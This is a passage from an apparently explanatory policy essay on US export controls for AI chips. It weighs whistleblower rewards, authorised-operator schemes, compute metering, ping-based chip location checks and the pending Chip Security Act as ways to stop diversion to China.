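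Rewards could tempt employees to exaggerate, so the bill requires anyone claiming one to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and it lets BIS ban people who repeatedly file reports it finds not credible. Conspirators would gain little by staging a violation, since the fine would exceed the reward. The bill also forbids retaliation and provides for reinstatement and double back pay, but the employee has to sue in a US court, so these protections would help someone in Malaysia much less than someone in the United States.

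The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk", meaning the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names three export-control bills that Congress has put in its annual defence bill, but not this one. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

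### Selling only to authorised operators

Grunewald has argued that restricting large volumes of chips to authorised operators would nearly solve the problem of diversion through resellers. These companies would run the chips in approved data centres and rent out the computing power. Buyers of small numbers of chips would be exempt, and everyone else would rent from the operators.

The argument that this would reduce the burden of enforcement and compliance is strong. Inspectors would have a short list of large buildings to check instead of thousands of small ones. Authorised operators would also risk losing a continuing business if they broke the rules. A five-person reseller could no longer take a $12 million order, so it would not have to trace the buyer's owners through the British Virgin Islands.

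The scheme's success depends heavily on who gets authorised. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, and OBON, the suspected buyer in the Super Micro case, leads Thailand's national AI effort. If the allegations are right, the largest known diversions went through the kind of company that might have applied for authorisation, and approval would have made later orders look safer. Proponents can reply that authorised operators would face regular, independent inspections, which partner status does not guarantee. Without those inspections, I would not expect the scheme to come close to solving the problem.

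The exemption could also let smugglers obtain chips. The table shows how many front companies a smuggler would need to buy 10,000 chips in a year.

| Yearly limit for each exempt buyer | Companies needed for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 8 chips (one server) | 1,250 |
| 320 chips (40 servers) | 32 |
| 1,700 chips | 6 |

The last limit comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which would have required licences worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the rule created three new licence exceptions. One covered small orders, up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A limit of one or two servers would be much harder to exploit, especially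 if BIS added up purchases by companies with the same owners or address.

A low limit would do more harm to honest buyers. A university or bank might want to own its machines, either to keep data in its own building or because it fears that an American company could one day cut it off. Renting can also cost more. Using the earlier figures, a company that bought 40 servers and ran them for four years would spend about $16 million, including $1 million a year for power, space and staff. Renting the same 320 chips around the clock would cost:

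320 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 4 ≈ $22.4 million

That is 40 percent more, although a company that needed the chips only half the time would save money by renting. Large cloud companies would take business from smaller rivals and could raise prices once customers had no alternative. Some foreign buyers might turn to Chinese chips. BIS could soften these effects by authorising several operators in each country, including local ones, and by letting buyers own servers that an authorised operator houses.

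The scheme also moves the customer checks from the reseller to the operator. A front company could rent the chips for a hidden Chinese user instead of buying them. This is an easier problem in one important way, because the operator keeps the hardware and can cut off a suspicious tenant the same day. It can also measure what the tenant uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators multiply each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed used, the running time and the number of chips. For 320 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers:

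989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds × 320 ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ operations

This is about as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Operators would report the totals twice a year, with bills and usage logs as evidence. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits moderately effective. They recommend that operators share information, because a tenant could stay below a reporting threshold by renting from several operators.

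The November 2026 rule goes part of the way towards this scheme. In the five listed countries, BIS can now decide which data centres receive chips, unless the buyer is American-owned. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same country does not, so the rule already raises the concern about concentration. But it does not reserve large volumes for a list of approved operators, and a reseller can still apply for a licence to supply almost anyone. Morrison Foerster note that it also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest the United States has come to a worldwide version of the scheme. Buyers can still move to countries that are not on the list, such as Japan. The alleged middleman for Megaspeed used a Japanese company.

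### Electronic location checks

All these proposals depend to some extent on people telling the truth about where the servers are. A location check can get some of this information from the chip instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a short message (a ping), and the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key built in at the factory. The landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

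No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds:

10 × 150 = 1,500 kilometres

The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in mainland China, since even Hainan, its southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because either distance or network congestion could cause it. An honest data centre therefore needs a landmark reasonably close by.

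Chip designers would pay for the method, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The method depends little on the reseller's honesty, because a reply signed by the chip is harder to forge than a certificate, and the Super Micro replicas could not have produced one.

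The location check works only when the chip is running and connected to the network. It can't track a server in a warehouse or on a ship, though BIS could treat a chip's failure to respond within a few months of its sale as a reason to visit. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements, and an attacker with unusually fast connections might make a chip seem closer to an approved site than it is. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip to a site and building many landmarks near high-risk countries. The check also can't reveal who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia, the check will show only that the servers are in Malaysia.

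The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Nvidia is already building the technology, so the claim that it can't be done is hard to take seriously, but making it work securely on every exported chip would take more work than building a prototype.

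The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. It is now one of the three export-control measures in the House's final version of the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The package had not yet become law, but The Business Times reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

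Passing the bill would not guarantee electronic checks. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including pings and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" does not mean random, so a buyer could prepare for each visit. Newsroom America adds that the options include attestations by companies. If the department chose those, the government would again be relying on a signed statement about where the chips are.
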